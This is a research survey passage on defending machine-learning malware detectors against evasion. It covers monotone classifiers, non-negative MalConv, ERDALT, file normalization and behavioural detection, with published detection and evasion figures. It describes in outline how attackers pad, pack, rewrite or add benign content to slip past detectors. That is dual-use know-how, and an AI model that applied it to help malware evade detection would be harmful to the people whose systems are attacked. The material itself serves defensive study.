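Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, tested how well detectors work on files from other collections. They trained decision trees on EMBER and BODMAS, using the 384 most useful EMBER features. The table gives the share of malware caught at two false positive rates by the model that performed best on the original data.

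| Test files | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out files from EMBER and BODMAS | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM: malware from working computer systems, 2022 | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO: tools for simulated attacks and custom malware | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M: a large, mostly older collection | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS: files built to test obfuscation, including packing | 9.4% | 3.0% |

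The model caught nearly all the malware in TRITIUM, so ordinary field malware doesn't necessarily defeat a static detector, whatever packing it contains. On ERMDS, it was barely better than guessing. (Its F1 score there was 83.7%, which looks respectable. But if the larger of the collection's two classes is the malicious one, a detector that flagged every file would score about 83.5%.)

Obfuscation may not explain the whole drop. The model also did badly on SOREL-20M, which wasn't designed to test obfuscation, so differences between collections can cause large losses on their own. Adding ERMDS to the training data didn't make this type of model more robust in general. It reached 96.9% detection on a mixed test set that included ERMDS, but its detection of malware in SOREL-20M fell from 35.5% to 6.0%.

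### Whether attackers aim at learned models

One objection to certificates is that they defend against a kind of attack that criminals rarely make. Attackers pad files to get around size limits and make unique builds to defeat lists of known files, and they were packing malware long before detectors used machine learning. Neither Krejsa nor Unit 42 describes an attempt to lower a model's score. Many published attacks also assume too much knowledge of the detector to be practical, according to He and colleagues. *"Real attackers don't compute gradients"*, a 2023 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues that Joyce and colleagues cite, makes the point in its title.

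The objection describes these reports fairly, but analysts would find it hard to recognise an attack on a model. They would easily notice 500 MB of padding, but a few hundred bytes chosen to lower a model's score could look like ordinary data. Attackers can also test their files against a commercial product and keep whatever evades it, without knowing whether a signature or a model made the decision. Edits made for other reasons also change the model's input. The packers in Aghakhani and colleagues' field samples caused a 42% miss rate, although nobody had designed them to fool that classifier.

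The objection applies more strongly to some certificates than to others. RS-Del's guarantee is mainly useful against an attacker who makes a small, carefully chosen edit, and these field reports contain no confirmed example of one. Chunk certificates cover appended text of the kind that defeated Cylance, and some partial packing, whether or not the attacker was trying to evade a model. Neither type of certificate covers full packing, 500 MB of padding or a rewritten program. Those methods already work against many products, so attackers have had little need for more precise edits.

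## Guarantees defined by the kind of edit instead of its size

Appending 500 MB of zeros takes an attacker hardly more work than appending 500 bytes, so a certificate with a size limit is easy to get around. A guarantee constrains attackers more if it covers every edit of an easy kind, however large, and leaves only edits that take real effort. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) argue this for edits that add content. They accept that attackers could still remove or rewrite parts of a program, but they consider it a gain to force attackers to do so.

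### Why added content cannot lower a monotone score

A monotone classifier's malice score can never fall when a feature value rises. Suppose that an attacker's edits can only raise feature values. Let φ(P) be the feature vector of a program P, s the score, and τ the threshold for flagging a file. If an edit turns P into P′, then

φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and therefore s(φ(P)) ≤ s(φ(P′)),

where the first inequality means that no feature is lower in P′ than in P. If s(φ(P)) is at least τ, so is s(φ(P′)), and the detector flags both programs. The same argument applies to every further edit, so neither the number of edits nor their size matters.

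So if the detector passes an edited program as harmless, it would have passed the original too. Attackers therefore cannot lower the share of malware that the detector catches by adding content of any kind.

Fleshman and colleagues give a simple case, a detector that looks for particular six-byte sequences, adds up the weights of those it finds and flags the file if the total is high enough. In the ordinary version, sequences typical of harmless software have negative weights, and adding the 41 most harmless-looking ones got every malicious file past the detector. When they allowed no negative weights, the attack never worked, but accuracy on unaltered files fell from 95.5% to 91.1%.

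The harder requirement is that edits never lower a feature. Many of EMBER's features don't meet it, including each byte value's share of the file. If a value makes up 10% of a 256,000-byte program, appending 256,000 bytes with other values lowers its share to 5%, but the count of that value stays the same. The table shows how the four families of edits affect different features of a program that was not packed before the edit.

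| Edit | Count of one byte value | Share of one byte value | Function in the import list | "Uses a packer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended content | Rises or stays | Rises or falls | Stays | Stays |
| Injected section | Rises or stays | Rises or falls | Rises or stays | Rises or stays |
| Packing | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | Often falls | Rises |
| Rewriting | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | Stays |

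Counts and import lists are therefore enough for a proof against added content, but not against packing or rewriting.

### Features that attackers can change in only one direction

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined in which direction an attacker could easily change each feature of an earlier detector. The features came from VirusTotal reports, which include a record of the program running in a sandbox. They kept eight of the 13 feature categories. They kept file accesses, for example, because an attacker can easily add a pointless read, but malware usually needs the reads it already makes. They dropped the network addresses a program contacts because an attacker can change these at will.

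They also redefined some features. They replaced the separate features for each packer with a single feature for any packer, because an attacker could lower one of the separate features by switching to another packer. They reversed the features for digital signatures, giving a program the value 1 if a particular trusted company has not signed it, because a signature is easy to remove and hard to obtain. And they merged the libraries in a program's import list with those it loads while running, because attackers can easily move a library from one group to the other.

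This merging extends the guarantee to some cases of packing. A packed program usually has a short import list, but it still loads the original libraries when it runs. If the sandbox records those loads, the packed copy keeps the original's features and gains the one for packing. The guarantee also covers a rewritten program as long as it still uses the same libraries, files and system settings. In both cases the sandbox must record the same behaviour before and after the edit, which malware can prevent by detecting the sandbox.

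The assumption about signatures is also open to doubt. In a 2019 account of its Defender antivirus product, Microsoft names several malware families that used trusted certificates, which attackers had in many cases obtained by impersonating real businesses. Incer and colleagues limited their list to well-known companies that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. An attacker who obtained a signature from one of those companies would lower a feature, and the proof would no longer apply.

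Incer and colleagues tested the monotone classifier on programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. Their first tests split the programs at random, which risks training on newer files than those in the test. They then trained on older scans and tested on newer ones. Averaged over five dates, the monotone classifier caught 61.9% of malware in these tests at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It reflects both the dropped features and the monotone constraint, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

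#### Running two classifiers together

Incer and colleagues avoided much of that loss with a detector that flags a file if either the monotone classifier or an ordinary one does. One version caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone classifier alone caught 56%, and permitted edits cannot hide any of those files. Attackers may still be able to hide the other 17%. The two classifiers share the allowance for false alarms, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

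Microsoft uses a similar arrangement. It added its first monotone models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018 and runs them alongside ordinary models because the monotone ones detect less malware overall. The monotone models ignore certificates and all other signs that a file is harmless. Microsoft says this is key to stopping attacks like the one that defeated Cylance's product with text from a video game. One of the monotone models protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught.

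That figure shows that monotone models are practical in a large product, but not how many of those programs contained content added to mislead a model. Microsoft gives no false positive rate. The final verdict comes from another model that combines the results of all the classifiers, so a monotone component guarantees the verdict only if that model is monotone too, or if the component can block a file by itself.

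### Why the constraint costs accuracy

A monotone classifier can't use evidence that a file is harmless. If a harmless program has every feature of a malicious one and some others, the classifier must give the harmless program at least as high a score, so it can't catch the malware without also flagging the harmless program.

How often this happens depends on how much the features record. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) describe Android apps by strings such as permissions and the names of system functions. They report this problem for 32% of malicious apps with a fixed list of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 strings, and 3% with every string in the app. More detailed features therefore reduce the unavoidable part of the loss, provided that attackers cannot easily remove them.

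The MalSets detector uses a language-processing model to turn each string, even one that never appeared in training, into a list of numbers. A small network processes each string separately, and MalSets keeps only the highest value in each position across all the strings. Adding a string can raise these maximums but never lower them. Therefore, only the last step, a weighted sum, needs a constraint, which is that none of its weights can be negative.

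Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating each detector monthly with 400 newly labelled apps. The attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The table shows the F1 score on unaltered apps and the share of initially detected malware that evaded detection under the strongest attack, which used full knowledge of the model.

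| Detector | F1 score | Evaded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5% | 100% |
| Same network, no negative weights in the last layer | 17.5% | 100% |
| Same network, no negative weights anywhere | 13.1% | 0% |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9% | 0% |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |

Constraining only the last layer of the ordinary network cut its F1 score by more than half and gave no protection, because added strings could still lower the values that reached that layer. MalSets scored slightly higher than the ordinary network and was never evaded, although the constraint lowered its score by a fifth.

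The proof covers any number of added strings, but Herzog and colleagues leave removed or disguised strings out of scope. Encrypting an app's strings or replacing its system calls can remove the features that made it look malicious. Monotone PDF classifiers were also vulnerable to deletions, and Chen and colleagues conclude that networks trained for both insertion and deletion are more robust against attackers who can do either.

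### Non-negative MalConv and its failures

Fleshman and colleagues also trained a version of MalConv without negative weights. They modified 1,000 malicious files by appending a section whose bytes they chose using full knowledge of the network. This attack succeeded on 95.4% of files against the ordinary MalConv and on 0.6% against the version without negative weights.

In theory the second figure should have been zero. MalConv fills up short files with a padding token, and because the malicious training files were shorter on average than the harmless ones, the network learned to treat padding as slightly malicious. Appended content replaces some of the padding, so even random bytes were enough to evade detection on these files. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the padding token's embedding at zero so that it carries no information.

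The restriction lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%, and the share of malware caught from 97.2% to 88.8%. The published precision and recall imply that both versions wrongly flagged roughly 9% to 10% of harmless files, which is far too many for an antivirus product. In a later comparison by Saha and colleagues, the restricted version was 88.36% accurate and the ordinary one was 98.61% accurate.

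Later attacks succeeded much more often. Saha and colleagues cite work that found the restricted MalConv as vulnerable as the original in some cases. In their own tests, small header edits let more than half of the programs evade it. Those edits overwrite bytes, so they can remove evidence as well as add it. In *Mal2GCN* (2021), Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili trace the weakness to the layer that turns each byte into eight numbers. Replacing one byte with another can lower some of those numbers, so MalConv as a whole is not monotone even if none of its weights are negative.

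The design offers some protection against appended content. MalConv keeps only each filter's strongest response, so new windows at the end of a file cannot reduce it. But a block inserted near the front changes which bytes share a 500-byte window, so the strongest response may disappear. Fleshman and colleagues expected their defence to work for insertions between functions too, but their proof does not establish this.

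Even for appended content, the protection depends on the output layer. Fleshman and colleagues warn against softmax, a common final step that compares a separate score for each label. With softmax, added content could raise the harmless score more than the malicious one, even if the network has no negative weights. Saha and colleagues say MalConv ends in a softmax layer. If their restricted version kept that layer, it was not monotone for appended content either.

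#### Adding code before compilation

Kargarnovin and colleagues instead made additions to a malicious program's source code. They inserted harmless-looking code that never runs and compiled the result, which changes bytes throughout the file. At least 99% of the 2,000 programs they made this way got past the restricted MalConv.

Their own detector, Mal2GCN, caught all 2,000 programs. It represents a program as a graph of functions that call one another and counts how often each function uses any of 500 system functions and 500 text strings. Without negative weights, its accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 97.4% for the unrestricted version. All 2,000 were variants of a single program, a tool called Lime Crypter, so the test is little evidence of how the detector would handle other malware.

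Its guarantee also has a gap because the detector averages over all functions. Adding code to existing functions can only raise the counts, but adding new functions can lower their average. If ten functions average 0.8 on some sign of malware, adding ten functions with a value of zero halves the average to 0.4. Taking the highest value instead of the average, as MalSets does, would prevent this dilution.

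### ERDALT and features that attackers can lower

Dropping every feature that an attacker can lower would discard much of EMBER, so in *Certifiably Robust Malware Detectors by Design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz try to combine such features into new ones that can only rise. They call their method ERDALT, short for "Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation".

They start from a theoretical result, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier working on suitable new features. The simplest example uses the detector's own verdict as the only new feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. If no permitted edit can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one, no permitted edit can lower this feature. (The published proof uses the score and assumes that a robust detector's score never falls. The paper's definition would allow a fall from 0.9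 to 0.7 with a threshold of 0.5, but using the verdict avoids the problem.)

The result means that considering only monotone detectors does not rule out a robust one. It gives little help in finding the new features, because the simplest example of them already requires a robust detector.

#### How ERDALT learns new features

ERDALT learns the features from pairs of original and altered programs. For each pair, it calculates the perturbation vector, which is the change in every feature. If an attacker replaces a call to the system function CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx, the count for CreateFile falls by 1 and the count for CreateFileEx rises by 1. A new feature that adds the two counts does not change, so a monotone classifier can use it safely.

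The detector has a linear layer, which forms weighted sums of the original features, followed by a monotone network. Training penalises the linear layer whenever a perturbation vector would lower one of the new features. Write L for the linear layer and δ₁, …, δₙ for the perturbation vectors of n successive edits. Because L is linear, the total change in the new features is

L(δ₁ + … + δₙ) = L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ).

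If no term on the right-hand side has a negative entry, none of the new features can decrease, so the monotone network's score cannot decrease either. An attacker can therefore repeat and combine the known edits any number of times without lowering the score.

The proof assumes a finite set of possible perturbation vectors, all known during training. This is plausible for replacing one function call with another, which changes the counts in the same way in every program. It does not hold for appended content if the features include byte shares, because the size of the change depends on the original file. Packing changes each program's features differently, so no short list of examples could cover it. A penalty during training also does not ensure that every known vector meets the condition, so a defender would have to check the finished layer. Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT empirically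 robust but not certified.

#### Detection and robustness in the tests

They trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless programs and tested on malware from 550 other families. They ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught. The defences could also learn from 1,033 altered programs. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one.

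| Features | Model | AUC | Still flagged after all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Ordinary boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| EMBER features that never fell in the examples | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| EMBER features that never fell in the examples | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| EMBER, combined by ERDALT | Monotone network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
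| 40 hand-picked features | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked features | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |

On the full set of EMBER features, monotone trees were no more robust than ordinary ones, because the attacks could lower feature values. ERDALT did much better, but 8 of the 200 programs still evaded it. Random forests, which are large sets of ordinary decision trees, had high accuracy and robustness on the selected features. Their robustness is unproven, though, and the test used only 200 programs.

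The AUC is also a poor guide to how useful these detectors would be in practice. A detector with an AUC of 93.0% could in principle catch anywhere from none to about 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Gimenez and colleagues do not report detection at a fixed false positive rate, so their results cannot be compared directly with the 61.9% detection rate that Incer and colleagues measured.

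The 40 hand-picked features include the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs that someone has removed a signature. Gimenez and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the source code and can add imports but not remove them. This assumption may fit a criminal who rents malware from its author, but malware authors have the source code, and a packer can hide most of a program's imports without it. These features therefore support a proof against added content, but not against packing or rewriting.

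### Putting a price on edits

Incer and colleagues treat each change as either easy for an attacker or too difficult to consider. A finer method would score every change by difficulty and certify a verdict against all combinations whose total score is within a limit. For example, adding an import might score 0, removing one 5 and obtaining a trusted signature 50. A certificate with a limit of 10 would then cover any number of added imports together with the removal of any two.

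Such a certificate could protect against mixed edits, which a purely monotone guarantee does not cover. It would be only as reliable as its prices, which can change quickly. Removing imports by hand takes skill, but an online packing service can hide them all for a fee. Packing would therefore need a single price for all the changes it makes, because pricing each import separately would greatly overstate the attacker's costs.

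Most of the certificates in earlier sections are local, meaning that each applies to the neighbourhood of a particular file. Monotonicity is a global property of the whole model, so it holds for every possible pair of feature vectors, including those of malware that nobody has seen yet. For a weighted sum, a defender can verify it once, before the model scans any files, by checking that no weight is negative.

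Some local guarantees cannot be made global. No useful detector can give the same verdict to every pair of files within 100 bytes of each other, because some pairs must fall on opposite sides of the boundary between harmless and malicious. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this for other classifiers, which is to give no verdict near the boundary. A malware detector that did this would need a rule for files without a verdict. Monotonicity avoids the problem because it allows verdicts to change, but only from harmless to malicious.

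### Reducing files to a standard form

A defender can also remove the effects of an edit before classifying the file. Let N be a program that puts files into a standard form. If a file x and its edited version x′ have the same standard form, so that N(x′) = N(x), then any detector that reads only that form gives them the same verdict. For instance, if N deletes all zeros from the end of a file, appending 500 MB of zeros does not change the verdict.

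This can be combined with a certificate on the standard form. If an attacker appends 500 MB of zeros and overwrites 50 other bytes, N removes the zeros and leaves a change of only 50 bytes, which is within RS-Del's typical radius of 137. But if the attacker also placed a single non-zero byte after the padding, N would leave all 500 MB in place because the file would no longer end in zeros. To prevent this, the rule would have to remove long runs of zeros anywhere in the file, and attackers could respond by padding with random bytes.

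If a detector deleted everything after a program's last section, appended content of any kind could not affect its result. But some programs, including many installers, read data stored after the last section. Malware could keep an encrypted copy of its main code there, and the detector would examine only the routine that loads it. Injected sections are even harder to remove because, as Fleshman and colleagues point out, obfuscation can make it impossible to tell whether a program uses a section.

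For packing, N would have to be an unpacker. If it restored the original program exactly, the original's certificate would apply to every packed copy. In practice, an unpacker often copies the program from memory after the restoring routine has run, and the copy can contain different addresses and a rebuilt import list. Those differences could easily exceed a radius of 137 bytes, though they might affect few enough chunks for a chunk certificate to hold.

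The defender also needs a policy for files that the unpacker cannot handle. Passing them all would give attackers an easy way to evade detection. Flagging them all would catch harmless software too, and because many harmless files are packed, even a small unpacking failure rate could produce many false alarms. Converting programs to a standard form cannot undo every rewrite, because no program can always tell whether two programs behave the same.

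### Guarantees about observed behaviour

A packed program has to restore its code before it can do any harm, and its actions are then much the same as the original's. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the monotone method to these actions, using classifiers that read a log of what a program does. Each new line in the log can raise the malice score but never lower it, so no amount of added harmless-looking activity can hide malicious activity that the detector has already flagged.

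Appended content and unused sections normally do not appear in a log of a program's behaviour. Packing adds lines for the steps that restore the program, but the detector's score cannot fall if the original lines still follow. The same guarantee covers a rewritten program that produces the same lines, even if almost none of its bytes match the original. Behavioural guarantees are therefore the best suited of the proposals here to packing and rewriting, at least in theory.

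Guarantees for classifiers that read logs of a program's system calls depend heavily on how the program is monitored. If malware detects the sandbox and stops, or waits until the recording ends, the log loses the lines that made it look malicious. The same happens if the malware's author replaces a system call with one the classifier has not learned to recognise. Running the classifier on the user's own computer makes it harder for malware to exploit the sandbox, but the malware may have stolen or encrypted files before its score reaches the threshold.

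Because the detector's score never falls, a harmless program that runs all day has more chances to cross the threshold than one that runs for a minute. A false positive rate for such a detector therefore means little without the length of the logs it was measured on.

### Whether a certificate makes a detector secure

In a 2025 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. One of them, Benjamin Rubinstein, also worked on RS-Del. Their main objection is that a certificate does not show that the verdict is right or rule out tampering with the file. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same answer can certify all of them and still be useless.

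They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker who can see a file's certified radius knows that no evasive version exists inside it and can search further away. This risk matters most for local certificates, since a monotone classifier has no radius to reveal.

Another objection is that a certified radius in one measure of distance can be much smaller in the measure that fits the attacker's changes. Suppose a certificate covers a straight-line distance of 0.3 across 2,381 EMBER features, as in Giri and colleagues' work. If an attacker changes every feature by the same amount, the certificate covers a change of only about 0.006 in each, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of features.

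Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is still an improvement, but think that calling it a guarantee will probably make users neglect other defences, creating "security theater". Their claim about users is a prediction, since they offer no measurements of how users respond to certificates.

The reply is stronger for malware than their general argument suggests, because a certificate can rule out a whole class of attacks on files the detector would otherwise catch. If a monotone detector passes malware to which an attacker has added content, it would also have passed the original file. A defender can therefore measure the remaining risk from additions by testing the detector on unaltered malware, without guessing what the next attack will add. An uncertified detector does not offer this guarantee, even if it has withstood many attacks.

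This does not answer the objection about users' expectations. Incer and colleagues' classifier missed almost two in five malicious programs before any attack, and its guarantee does not apply to those. A buyer who read only that attackers "cannot evade" the detector would be misled about how much malware it catches.

### A checklist for judging a claim

The table lists six things to check before relying on a claim of certified robustness, using Incer and colleagues' monotone classifier as an example.

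| What to check | Question | Incer and colleagues' classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Edit types | Which edits does the proof cover, and can an attacker combine them? | Any combination of additions, and packing if the sandbox still sees the same behaviour; not removing an import or gaining a trusted signature |
| Units | What does the limit measure, and how far does a known edit move a file in that unit? | No limit on size |
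| Starting file | Which file must the detector flag for the guarantee to apply? | The malware before the edit, which it flagged in 61.9% of cases on average |
| False positive rate | How many harmless files does the same detector flag, and on how recent a collection? | About 1% soon after training; 9.1% about ten months later for one model without retraining |
| Parser and other tools | What software must work correctly before the classifier sees the file? | VirusTotal's file analysis, packer detection and sandbox |
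| Share of field edits covered | How many changes between real versions of malware fall within the proof? | Not measured |

To fill in the last row, researchers would need pairs of successive versions from the same malware family. They could then count the pairs in which the detector flags the older version and the newer one differs from it only by edits that the proof covers.
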